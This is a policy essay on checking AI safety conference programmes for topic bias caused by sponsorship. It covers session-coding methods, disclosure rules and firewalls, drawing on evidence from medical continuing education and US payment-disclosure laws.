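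Carlat (2008), in *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased*, accused Cervero and He of looking for effects on patients when ACCME had asked about bias. One of the ten papers they relied on was a review of 29 studies of doctors' dealings with drug companies, which concluded that these dealings usually led doctors to favour the company's drug. Cervero and He objected that none of the 29 studies had measured what happened to patients. Carlat replied that a drug advertisement is biased even if it is accurate and has never hurt anyone. His criticism of Cervero and He is fair, but only two of the 29 studies dealt solely with accredited courses, so his view that the evidence of bias was overwhelming goes too far.

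Defenders of company support have a reasonable case. A great many professionals filled in these forms, and nearly all of them thought the courses were fair. Policy and Medicine's *Continuing Medical Education* (2013) argued that a proposal to look harder for bias would add expense and achieve little, because large studies had already failed to find any. If many courses had been crude sales pitches, some of these doctors would surely have complained, so the surveys are decent evidence that few were.

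However, attendees can't report a talk that nobody scheduled. Doctors rated the company-funded symposia at Pri-Med highly despite their narrow range of topics. Attendees may also not recognise company funding. *State of play of CME in Europe in 2015* records that a panel of learners worried about bias from company money but did not seem to understand when companies were paying. They trusted events held with national society meetings, some of which may have had industry funding. *Clinician attitudes about commercial support of continuing medical education* (Tabas, Boscardin and colleagues, 2011) surveyed American attendees, who were also concerned about bias, according to I.M. Matters' *Physicians wary of commercially supported CME, but loath to cut it* (2011). People seem much more likely to suspect company-funded education in general than a course they have just attended.

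An AI safety conference might learn a little more by asking attendees which risk they had expected to hear about and didn't. Bregger, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity, inclusion, and bias in Continuing Medical Education activities*, analysed 5,284 evaluations from an American hospital system. Attendees could describe any biased content, and only ten comments concerned commercial bias. They could also say whether they were satisfied with the diversity of speakers and content. Seven comments dealt with the coverage of health inequities, including one from somebody who wished the panel had discussed patients without access to excellent care. Some attendees can evidently name an omission if given the chance. A conference could use such answers for planning, but they would be a poor measure of topic bias, because people who attend a conference tend to be interested in what it covers.

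### Choosing the list of risks

A better check is to count what was on the programme and compare it with a list of risks from an outside source. The auditor, who could be an organiser or an outsider, should choose the list before reading the programme. Otherwise it is tempting to choose a list of risks they already believe are missing.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers eight risks: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and loss of human autonomy. The list is short and more than 100 experts contributed to the report, but the list deliberately leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. An auditor who used only the 2026 list would not notice that a programme had nothing on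 discrimination.

*The AI Risk Repository* from MIT (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, since updated) is much broader. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 narrower categories, each with a definition that a coder can apply. The definitions help with words like "privacy". Leaks of personal data by a model and malicious surveillance fall into different categories, so a programme that covers only the first doesn't get credit for the second.

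*Regulating AI* (2026) compares the percentage of American state committees' AI reports that mention each risk with the percentage of the repository's sources that do. This is a good way to find gaps, but it can't show how much time a risk deserves. For example, only 3 per cent of the repository's frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, which could mean that the subject is unimportant or that it is new.

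Expert ratings of severity can help identify neglected risks in a programme. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which 272 experts rated the repository's 24 risks. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, companies and states racing each other at the expense of safety, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. If a programme has no session on one of these, the organisers should at least be able to explain why.

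Saeri and colleagues also searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of each risk. Almost none acknowledged racing or the concentration of power. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment (85 per cent against 15). The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed at the time. If companies avoid the same subjects at conferences as in their documents, sponsored sessions should seldom deal with racing or the concentration of power, and an auditor could test this prediction.

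Neither list is fully independent of the industry. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the International AI Safety Report, although its writers had full discretion over the content. Some of the companies in Saeri and colleagues' sample help fund the MIT group behind the repository. It is safer to use both lists and add anything the conference's critics say is missing.

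The auditor should also write down beforehand which risk is the main test and which way they expect the gap to run. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of AI conference papers, did something similar by stating which results would count against its argument. Choosing the main test in advance matters because 24 categories offer many chances to find a gap by accident. If sponsorship makes no difference and each category independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent.

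### Coding the sessions

Two coders separately read every session description and record the main risk it deals with. Before they start, a third person should remove the sponsors' names and the speakers' employers from the descriptions. A description may still reveal a sponsor by mentioning a company's product, so it helps to ask the coders afterwards to guess which sessions had sponsors. If they guess well, their coding was not really blind.

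Anyone checking a programme should record each speaker's position on a risk as well as the topic. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) separates papers that endorse a risk as real and serious, contest it or simply describe it. Without that distinction, a talk arguing that fears about jobs are a distraction would count as coverage of the risk to jobs. Session length and room size are also worth recording, since a ten-minute talk in a side room is not equivalent to a keynote.

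Some categories need a careful rule. If the main test is harm from products that people can already use, the repository's distinction between risks that arise before and after deployment is not enough, because losing control of a future system would also happen after deployment. Coders need to ask whether the session is about a product that was already in use when the programme came out.

Session titles are a poor guide to which risks a programme covers. Strauss and colleagues used language models to estimate that only 15 to 35 per cent of papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems after release. They also observed that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be fixed before release, rather than as something to measure in use. A session called "Bias in language models" could be about fixing bias before release or measuring it afterwards.

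The auditor should then report how often the two coders agreed. The raw percentage is misleading when most sessions obviously don't belong in a category, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they agreed every time. Suppose two coders read 120 session descriptions, and each marks 28 as dealing with harm from deployed products. Both mark the same 22 and both leave the same 86 unmarked, so they agree on 108 of the 120, or 90 per cent. If they had each picked 28 sessions at random, they would still have agreed about 64 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.72.

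A coding scheme for conference sessions will probably need a trial run and some rewriting, because coders can disagree about which risks a text acknowledges. When coders working with Saeri and colleagues judged whether a passage from a company document acknowledged any AI risk, agreement between pairs (kappa) ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. Choosing which of 24 risks the passage acknowledged was harder still. The number of labels two coders shared, divided by the number that either used, averaged between 0.48 and 0.64.

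A language model could do some of the coding when there are thousands of sessions. The model that Saeri and colleagues used agreed with people more closely than the people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88 on the same judgement. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, however, and an auditor would do well to avoid a sponsor's own model. People can code an ordinary conference without a model. If two people each coded 120 sessions at five minutes a session, they would need about 20 hours in total, so expense is not a very strong objection.

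### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a conference has 120 sessions, and sponsors paid for 40 of them. The two coders discussed the sessions they disagreed about and settled on a final list. Harm from deployed products is the subject of 4 of the 40 sponsored sessions and 24 of the other 80.

| | Sessions | On harm from deployed products | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 40 | 4 | 10% |
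| Other | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The gap is 20 percentage points. If the sponsored sessions had covered the subject as often as the others, there would have been 12 such sessions instead of 4. The uncertainty comes from the standard error of the difference:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 80) ≈ 0.070

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 6 points to about 34. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it is too wide to show whether the difference is modest or very large. The formula is only approximate when one of the counts is as low as 4. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives an interval of about 4 to 32 points.

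The coders' disagreements affect the result more than the choice of formula does. The coders disagreed about 12 sessions and left six of them off the final list. If four of those six were sponsored and belonged on the list, the sponsored count would double to 8 of 40. The gap would shrink to 10 points, with an interval from about −6 to 26, so the programme would no longer provide clear evidence of a difference. An auditor should therefore publish the result under each coder's original decisions as well as the agreed ones.

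Many safety conferences are also much smaller than this. With 2 of 20 sponsored sessions and 6 of 20 others, the percentages would be the same, but the interval would run from about −4 to 44 percentage points. Organisers of a small meeting would have to combine several years of programmes to learn much.

Even with 120 sessions, the result would show only that sponsored sessions dealt with product harms less often than the rest of the programme. It would not show that 30 per cent was the right share, that the conference as a whole neglected the subject, or that sponsors caused the gap. Organisers might have put talks on product harms in the unsponsored slots because they expected sponsors to cover other things.

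### Other explanations for a gap

Companies may sponsor meetings and sessions that already suit them, so that the programme attracts the money without being changed by it. This reverse causation makes comparisons between different conferences especially unreliable. Wang found that machine learning and computer vision conferences gained many sponsors between 2015 and 2024, while theory conferences gained hardly any. Silva found that four big machine learning and AI conferences, including NeurIPS, published 76 per cent of the papers in the study but only 12 per cent of those focused on race. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO published 2.5 per cent of all the papers and 55 per cent of those on race. These conferences deal with different subjects and would differ even without sponsors, so the difference is not in itself evidence that NeurIPS's many sponsors influenced its programme.

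One way to check for a sponsor's influence is to compare a conference's programmes before and after the sponsor arrives or leaves. If the programme covered product harms just as rarely three years before a new sponsor arrived, that sponsor can't be the reason. The comparison needs several years from before the sponsor's arrival, because a company may join when it sees a programme already moving in its direction. It is also of little use if one company leaves but another with the same owner stays on as a sponsor.

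The popularity of topics changes too, sometimes quickly. Silva found that AI safety papers rose from 1.5 per cent of all papers in 2023 to 4.0 per cent in 2024 across ten conferences. A conference that gained an AI company as a sponsor between those years would probably have had more safety talks anyway. Subtracting the change at similar conferences whose sponsors stayed the same helps correct for this. If product harms' share of the programme fell by 10 percentage points at the conference with the new sponsor and by 7 at the others, sponsorship could account for only the remaining 3.

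Sponsors' staff also propose talks on what they work on, and Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers concentrate on alignment and on testing before release. Comparing accepted with rejected proposals helps separate the effect of what people propose from the effect of what the committee chooses. In the invented example, suppose people sent in 100 proposals for the sponsored slots, 10 of them on product harms, and 200 for the other slots, 60 of them on product harms. If the committee accepted 40 per cent of each kind, the programme would have exactly the 4 of 40 and 24 of 80 sessions in the table, and the whole gap would come from what people proposed.

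A shortage of proposals about a risk would not quite rule out the sponsors' influence, because some people may not propose a talk that they expect a sponsored session to reject. Rejected proposals may also be worse than accepted ones, so the auditor should compare accepted and rejected proposals that received similar scores from reviewers, where scores exist. Organisers usually invite keynote speakers, so there are no rejected keynote proposals to examine. The nearest substitute would be a list of the people the organisers considered but did not invite.

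Finally, a conference may have a narrow scope for good reasons; a workshop on biological weapons need not cover hiring software. Before counting, the auditor should read the conference's call for papers and remove the risks it plainly excludes. Earlier calls are also worth reading, because a sponsor could influence the scope. If a conference dropped labour from its call the year after an AI company began to sponsor it, counting only what the new call covers would hide the change.

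| Other explanation | Sponsored against other sessions | Before against after a sponsor | Accepted against rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies sponsor what already suits them | No help if companies chose the sessions | Helps, given several earlier years | Helps only if repeated for years before the sponsor came |
| Sponsors' staff propose what they work on | No help | No help | Helps |
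| Fashions change | Helps, if all the sessions are from one year | Helps only with similar conferences for comparison | Helps, if all the proposals are from one year |
| The conference has a narrow scope | Helps, if all the sessions had the same scope | Helps, if the scope stayed the same | Helps, once proposals outside the scope are removed |

No single comparison addresses all four explanations. The most convincing evidence would be that a committee began rejecting more proposals on product harms after its conference gained a sponsor, while committees at similar conferences did not.

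### Checks on AI conferences so far

Nobody appears to have published a check of this kind on an AI safety conference. The closest is Silva's study, which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. Of the 2,182 papers it classed as AI safety, 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Catastrophic risks were also scarce, with only 28 of the safety papers mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These papers therefore don't show the focus on catastrophe that some people might expect sponsors to encourage.

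Some of the contrast between safety and ethics follows from Silva's definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. The analysis compares conferences and years, not levels of sponsorship, so it can identify a neglected subject but cannot link the neglect to company money. The same limitation applies to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences to study how far safety and ethics researchers work together.

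Someone could combine Silva's data with Wang's record of sponsors, since both cover NeurIPS, AAAI (another general AI conference) and ACL (a conference on language processing) from 2020 to 2024. Nearly every leading conference has had sponsors, so they would have to compare years with more sponsorship to years with less. That comparison would be rough without knowing how much sponsors paid. Silva also included only main-track papers, which go through peer review and are probably the hardest part of a programme for a sponsor to influence. Someone would still need to hand-code the keynotes, panels and sponsored sessions, where the clearest cases in medicine arose.

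Organisers could check a programme for neglected risks more easily than outsiders, because they know which sponsor paid for which session and have the rejected proposals. They could release counts by topic without naming anyone whose proposal they turned down.

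## Making sponsors and speakers disclose

Disclosure is a popular safeguard because it requires so little change. The sponsor keeps its benefits and the organisers keep the money, and someone only has to add a page to the website. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure.

People hope disclosure will have three effects. Attendees who know who paid might take that into account. Sponsors and speakers might behave differently if they expect others to see the payments. Journalists and researchers might use the records to find problems that nobody at the conference noticed. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others, so organisers should decide which they want before they decide what to publish.

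### What speakers and companies leave out

None of this works if sponsors and speakers don't disclose their ties. In *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference*, Clovis Faggion examined EuroPerio, a triennial congress on gum disease that drew more than 10,000 people in May 2025. Dental companies sponsored 40.5 per cent of the main lectures, yet only 6 of the 163 invited presenters disclosed a possible conflict of interest on the congress website. None of the six gave details, and one mentioned "funding from industry partners" without naming any.

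Faggion also watched recordings of 160 speakers. Of these, 49 said they had no conflict, 32 declared one and 79 said nothing either way. The median statement lasted seven seconds, although some speakers had ties to more than ten companies. The congress had a standard form for these statements, but only 39 speakers used it.

Faggion did not compare the statements with payment records, so some of the 79 may have had nothing to declare. An attendee couldn't tell those speakers from ones who were hiding something. The congress's written procedures, which are more informative than most of the slides, let companies propose the subjects, speakers and chairs of industry sessions, subject to the organising committee's approval.

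Speakers with more to declare may also show their disclosures for less time. *Assessment of Comprehensibility of Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures* timed the disclosure slides in 240 talks at a 2019 congress on multiple sclerosis. Speakers with no conflicts left the slide up for an average of 6.0 seconds, and those with heavy conflicts for 2.9 seconds, which is too short to read a long list of companies. The correlation was weak, and only 23 speakers had heavy conflicts.

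Australia put the duty on companies instead. In 2007 a tribunal made the drug industry's trade body, Medicines Australia, publish details of every event for health professionals that its members sponsored. *Mandatory Disclosure of Pharmaceutical Industry-Funded Events for Health Professionals* (Robertson, Moynihan and colleagues, 2009) analysed the first six months. Companies reported 14,649 events costing about A$31 million, including about A$17 million for food, drink, travel and accommodation. Most events were modest, but Novartis spent A$10,993 per person to send six eye specialists to a two-day conference in Spain.

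Compliance seems to have been much better than at EuroPerio, but companies did not have to report the facts that matter most for a programme: who spoke, whether the sponsor had suggested the speaker or the content, and what other ties the speaker had to the sponsor. Topics often matched the sponsor's products, which could mean that sponsors chose the topics or that they paid for events already on those topics. Robertson and colleagues inferred that companies influenced the content of most events, because the companies disclaimed responsibility for only 9 per cent. That inference goes too far, since nobody had asked the companies about their role.

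Medicines Australia later changed its code so that companies report payments to individual health professionals, as Brax and colleagues mention. But the newer reports leave out meals, according to Lexchin’s *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026), and companies provided food or drink at over 90 per cent of their events. The older reports had included meals but not payments to individuals.

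### What listeners do with a disclosure

Davis, Galliher and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Conflicts of Interest in Research Presented in CME Venues*, tested whether knowing about a conflict of interest changes what people notice. They chose 19 research talks from two American meetings for family doctors in 2005. Almost all the speakers had declared a possible conflict. Two trained monitors attended each talk, and only one knew what the conflict was. For 17 of the talks, a paid reviewer also read the slides twice, before and after learning about the conflict.

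The evaluators had to say whether the talk mentioned a product that only one company sold. Those who knew of the conflict said yes 61 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who did not. Davis and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant, but their test treated the two sets of answers as unrelated groups. Comparing the answers within each of the 36 pairs is more sensitive. The informed evaluator was more inclined to report such a product in 10 pairs, and the uninformed evaluator in two. If knowing of the conflict made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

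The evidence is still thin. Most of the talks count twice among the 36 pairs, so the 4 per cent is too low. The reviewers may also have spotted more on a second reading regardless of what anyone had told them. Informed evaluators were also somewhat less convinced by the speakers' evidence, finding it less convincing in 11 pairs and more convincing in four. Davis and colleagues left out ordinary attendees because their ratings at earlier meetings had often differed from those of trained monitors. At best, then, disclosure helps people whose job is to look for bias.

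People who notice a conflict of interest may still not correct for it enough. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers who gain if the person they advise gets the answer wrong. In experiments of this kind, one participant estimates something, such as the price of a house, with help from a better-informed participant who earns more if the estimate is too high. People did not discount the advice enough even when they knew about the adviser's interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons: advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they feel that disclosing their interest entitles them to push harder.

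Suppose a house is worth $200,000. An adviser with a secret interest tells the buyer it is worth $220,000, and the buyer believes him. If the adviser has to disclose the interest, he says $240,000 instead. The buyer takes off $10,000 to be safe and overestimates the value by $30,000 rather than $20,000.

Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, also found that after an adviser disclosed an interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. A programme committee might feel a good deal of this pressure, though a conference audience feels little because nobody sees whether a listener agrees. If a committee member says "I should mention that my employer is a sponsor" and then recommends a speaker, the others may find it awkward to object.

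Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, and some researchers argue that feedback, penalties and professional norms limit the harm outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that many of the favourable experiments made it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing was lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in this argument because he co-authored the unfavourable experiments. Still, the reply seems right for safety conferences, where a speaker from an AI company who plays down a risk usually believes what he is saying and the audience has no correct answer to compare it with.

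Disclosure can also reduce trust in people who have no conflict. Genevieve Kanter, who studied patients' reactions when the US government published industry payments to doctors, told Relias Media that the publicity harmed the reputation of all doctors, including those who took nothing. She suggested that doctors without ties should say so. Conference speakers could do the same, and a required statement of "none" would be more useful than no statement, as with the 79 speakers at EuroPerio.

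### Whether publicity changes what people do

The best evidence on behaviour comes from payments to American doctors. Several states made drug companies report these payments before the federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act required it nationwide from August 2013. The government has published the reports on its Open Payments website since September 2014. The reports cover fees, meals and travel for individual doctors, so they are closer to disclosure of a speaker's ties than to disclosure of a conference's sponsorship.

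Researchers rarely have payment records from places where nobody had to report. In *Mandatory Disclosure*, Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019) were able to use national data that twelve drug companies had released, mostly because of legal settlements. The data covered $316 million paid to 316,622 doctors between 2009 and 2011. In the three states that made payments public, doctors who accepted less than $100 received less than similar doctors elsewhere, while those who accepted more than $100 received more. Payments in places that collected reports but kept them confidential looked no different from payments in places with no law.

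This suggests that publicity affects behaviour but filling in forms does not, and that casual recipients drop out while the most valuable ones stay and are paid more. Money also shifted from speaking and meals to consulting. A conference that asked speakers only about their speaking fees would miss the money that had moved.

The three states that made payments public, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, also banned or limited gifts, which would reduce small payments by itself, so it is hard to isolate the effect of disclosure. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Massachusetts before and after it put its records online in November 2010, when the other rules were already in force. After that date, doctors received fewer payments, and the average payment rose among those who still took them.

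Studies of the federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act give mixed results. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) followed payments to 50,000 doctors from the makers of 16 diabetes drugs over 29 months. Average monthly payments did not change detectably when the records went online, and they may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found that companies bought meals for fewer doctors after the law, but it found no clear change in travel payments. Each of its main estimates rested on only 16 yearly figures.

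Rhee, Stanic and Ross (2020), in *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, used orthopaedic surgeons as a comparison group because a 2007 settlement had already made the main implant makers disclose what they paid. From 2014 to 2017 the median value of payments to other surgeons fell by 8.9 per cent relative to orthopaedic surgeons, while the number of payments rose by 9 per cent. In absolute terms, the median for other surgeons rose from about $171 to $188, but the orthopaedic median rose faster. All the figures date from after the federal law took effect, so they can't show what happened when it began.

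These studies cover different doctors and years, but several suggest that small payments are easier to discourage than large ones. Lexchin reports the same pattern for all specialties from 2014 to 2018. The proportion of doctors taking money fell, but those receiving more than $50,000 a year kept receiving as much or more.

Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, argue that the design of a law decides whether it works. They estimated that the Massachusetts law, with its searchable records and fines, cut travel payments by 44 per cent, and they found no statistically significant effect in Maine, Minnesota or West Virginia. The argument is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak. Their figures imply a larger fall in Minnesota, about 51 per cent, which narrowly missed significance. Maine and West Virginia had repealed their laws in 2011, before the data begin, so the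 study could hardly have measured the effects of those laws.

Prescribing matters more to patients than payments do, and researchers disagree even more about how disclosure affects it. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states over four years. Doctors in Massachusetts wrote fewer brand-name prescriptions after the state's 2009 disclosure law than the others did. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* put the fall at about 4 per cent, using figures for doctors at academic medical centres. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) studied the same law by comparing doctors in counties along the state border. INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* gives that study's estimate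 for branded statins, a type of cholesterol drug, as a fall of 46 to 54 per cent. Both studies are careful, but their estimates differ by a factor of about ten, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The estimated effect of a law can depend heavily on which state is used for comparison. A study of Maine's earlier law, reported by Medical Economics, found that the share of branded statins fell by 0.8 percentage points compared with New Hampshire and by 5.3 points compared with Rhode Island. It found little or no effect in West Virginia.

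Chao and Larkin found that the change began before Massachusetts released any data, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused it by reading the records. Some doctors may have turned down meals and prescribed differently to avoid looking biased later. This is encouraging for organisers, because disclosure could affect speakers even if no attendee opens the page.

However, the Massachusetts law also restricted gifts, which may explain much of its effect. King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and influence*, tracked four new psychiatric drugs and found market shares 39 to 83 per cent lower in states that banned gifts. Disclosure alone was associated with a much smaller reduction, but the disclosure-only states in their study kept the records from the public, so the comparison is slightly biased against disclosure. Lexchin concludes that there is no evidence that Open Payments has changed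 prescribing. By contrast, *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (2026) cites earlier studies that linked the federal law to fewer brand-name prescriptions, though only for some drugs and places.

### What outsiders can find out

Disclosure has a much clearer record as a tool for investigation. *Physician Payments from Industry* matched the federal payment records with prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and found that doctors who took company money had higher prescribing costs. Nobody could have made this comparison nationally without the payment records. The finding doesn't prove that the payments raised costs, but officials can use it to decide where to look.

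The records also let outsiders check people's own disclosures. Lexchin describes a study of 270 American doctors who wrote clinical guidelines published in 2020. Of these, 101 had declared no financial conflict although companies had reported paying them. The mismatch could be found because the companies had to report the payments separately. A conference can do the same by asking sponsors which speakers they pay and comparing the answers with what the speakers say.

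In Australia, an independent audit of the first event reports picked out 951 for review, and the industry's own committee eventually found that 21 of the 14,649 events had breached its code. Without the reports, it would probably have found none. Where disclosure is not required, investigators depend on luck and persistence. The Coca-Cola emails, for example, came to light only through years of freedom of information requests.

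Disclosure has been shown to help people investigate, which is one of the three results hoped for. It probably also changes some behaviour, mainly by discouraging small payments, though money may move to larger or less visible forms. There is little evidence that it helps an ordinary audience correct for bias. None of the evidence comes from AI conferences, but the case for investigation applies to them most easily, because investigation needs only accurate records and somebody willing to read them.

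### What an AI conference should publish, and when

Existing disclosure rules at AI conferences deal more with papers than with talks. The 2025 NeurIPS paper template required authors to declare who funded the work and any related financial interests. The declaration appears only in the final version, to keep authors anonymous during review. It doesn't cover keynote speakers and panellists who haven't submitted a paper, though their ties probably matter more because organisers invite them. Pages for the 2025 and 2026 Alignment Workshops list speakers' employers, but a professor who consults for an AI company would appear there only as a professor.

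Conferences are no better at disclosing sponsorship. Klaudia Jaźwińska looked at prominent technology ethics conferences for Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* and found that many listed no donors and had no published sponsorship policy. Recent safety meetings are only slightly better.

Jaźwińska recommends publishing the sponsors, the amounts and the benefits before the conference, so that speakers and attendees can decide whether to take part. People who object have the most influence before they commit themselves, so a list published on the opening morning, after they have paid for flights, comes too late. In November 2021 several speakers withdrew from a conference on power and accountability in technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, after learning that the Koch Foundation was a sponsor. In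 2016 a European conference on privacy and data protection stopped taking money from the data analysis company Palantir after participants pulled out in protest.

The following schedule would suit most AI safety conferences. The items on sessions adapt what Robertson and colleagues wanted Australian companies to report.

| What to publish | When |
|---|---|
| Each sponsor and its owner, the amount or the value of services, and the benefits it receives | When the call for papers or registration opens, whichever is earlier; later sponsors within a week of signing |
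| For each sponsored session, who paid and who proposed the topic, speakers and chair | With the first draft of the programme |
| Financial ties of speakers, chairs and programme committee members, including "none" | Beside each person's name when the conference announces it |
| Total costs, final amounts and the sponsorship share | Within three months of the end of the conference |

Speakers should disclose jobs, shares, consulting, research grants and paid travel from the past three years. They should also disclose free computing time and early access to unreleased models, which can be worth more to a researcher than a fee. Naming the company and the type of tie is enough in most cases. Requiring exact sums would deter some speakers without telling the audience much more.

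Sponsors should disclose payments of any size, because a threshold hides small payments that add up. Robertson and colleagues made this argument about state laws that exempted payments below $100. Conferences should also publish the records in a table that people can search and download. Robertson and colleagues had to convert Australia's reports from PDF files before they could count anything. Old sponsor pages should stay online, because anyone checking for changes in the programme needs several years of them. Chen and colleagues found that some drug companies deleted their figures at the end of each quarter or year.

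Somebody has to enforce the disclosure rule. EuroPerio appears to have left the biographies on its website to the presenters, and one still contained the organisers' internal instructions. A conference could leave a speaker's name off the programme until the disclosure statement arrives. Organisers would have to chase speakers for it, but they already do that for titles and photographs.

Some researchers will object that such lists stigmatise people who work with companies, and critics in medicine have compared disclosure rules to McCarthyism. The objection is partly fair in AI safety, where much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Asking everyone the same questions, including academics with foundation grants, makes the list less accusatory. Sponsors may object too, particularly if they have negotiated a discount, but organisers can cite FAccT, which published what each sponsor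 gave in 2022. The easiest approach is to include a commitment to publish the amounts in the sponsorship agreement from the start, before anyone has a reason to keep a particular figure private.

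## Keeping sponsors out of programme decisions

Disclosing a sponsor's influence doesn't remove it. A firewall is meant to, so its rules have to cover every way a sponsor could affect the programme. Written rules work much better against some of these than against others.

### What a firewall has to block

Paid speaking slots are the easiest to deal with, because anyone can check whether a conference's price list includes talks, as the AI for Good Summit's did.

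Topic suggestions from sponsors are harder to prevent, because they can look like help. In 2005 the US Senate Finance Committee asked the 23 largest drug companies how they awarded grants for doctors' courses. According to its 2007 report, *Use of Educational Grants by Pharmaceutical Manufacturers*, several companies had policies against suggesting topics or speakers to course providers, but made an exception if the provider asked. A provider who wants the grant has good reason to ask. A conference's rule therefore has to stop sponsors from offering suggestions and organisers from requesting them.

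Companies also nominate speakers. *Off-Label Promotion, On-Target Sales* (Fugh-Berman and Melnick, 2008) describes drug companies giving organisers lists of recommended speakers. Nobody says the organisers must use the list, but everyone understands that some company-paid speakers will appear. Melnick worked in the industry for more than five years, and parts of the article rest on personal experience. A rule can ban such lists, but it can't do much about speakers the organisers would think of without one because companies have spent years paying for their talks.

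A sponsor can add a topic to a conference by earmarking money for it, without discussing the programme. Suppose a conference has planned 20 sessions and a sponsor offers $10,000 for one on protecting AI models from theft. If the organisers had already planned that session, the gift frees $10,000 for something else, but otherwise it adds a subject. If sponsors give to a general fund instead, the organisers decide what an extra session should be about, though sponsors can still choose to give only to conferences whose subjects they like.

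A rule that keeps sponsors out of programme decisions may not cover their employees, who can sit on the committee that chooses the talks. No rule can stop organisers from worrying about next year's funding, either. Fugh-Berman and Melnick say that "unrestricted" grants to teaching hospitals work through a sense of obligation, without any explicit bargain.

Organisers can reduce this pressure by collecting the money before they choose the programme, and by giving fundraising and programme decisions to different people. In 2003 the US health department's inspector general recommended that drug companies similarly separate the staff who award grants from the staff who sell drugs. The separation was not always complete. One company's policy, which the Senate staff quoted, let its marketing department decide first whether the subject of a grant request was of interest.

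### The medical accreditor's rules

The American accreditor, ACCME, has issued three main versions of its standards on company money, in 1992, 2004 and 2020. Murray Kopelow, who ran ACCME while it drafted the second version, said that on conflicts of interest the 1992 standards "only demand disclosure". He explained in *Commercial Support for Continuing Medical Education* (Kopelow, 2003) that this left the audience to detect any bias, which was too much to ask of people who had come to learn.

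ACCME's *Standards for Commercial Support* (2004) listed six decisions that companies must not control: what doctors need to learn, the aims of the course, its content, the people who shape it, the teaching methods and the evaluation. The company and the course provider had to sign an agreement, and the company could not make its funding conditional on the provider taking its advice about speakers or content.

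Providers also had to resolve conflicts of interest before the course began. HCPLive, a medical news site, lists several methods, such as keeping speakers off subjects on which they have a conflict, stopping them from recommending treatments, and asking other experts to review their slides. At an AI conference, a formal power to review slides could make it easier for organisers to ask speakers for cuts, as the AI for Good Summit's organisers did with Abeba Birhane two hours before her keynote. To reduce that risk, organisers could limit reviewers to asking for missing evidence and set a review deadline a week before the talk.

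ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) took full effect in January 2022. Most of its changes to the earlier rules made them stricter.

| | 2004 standards | 2020 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Planning decisions | Free of company "control" | Free of company "influence or involvement" |
| Ties that speakers and planners report | Relevant ones from the past 12 months | All ties to healthcare companies from the past 24 months |
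| Who judges whether a tie is relevant | The individual | The course provider |
| Ties of a spouse or partner | Covered | Not covered |
| Promotion in the teaching room | None immediately before, during or after | None within 30 minutes |
| Giving companies attendees' contact details | No rule | Only with the attendee's consent |

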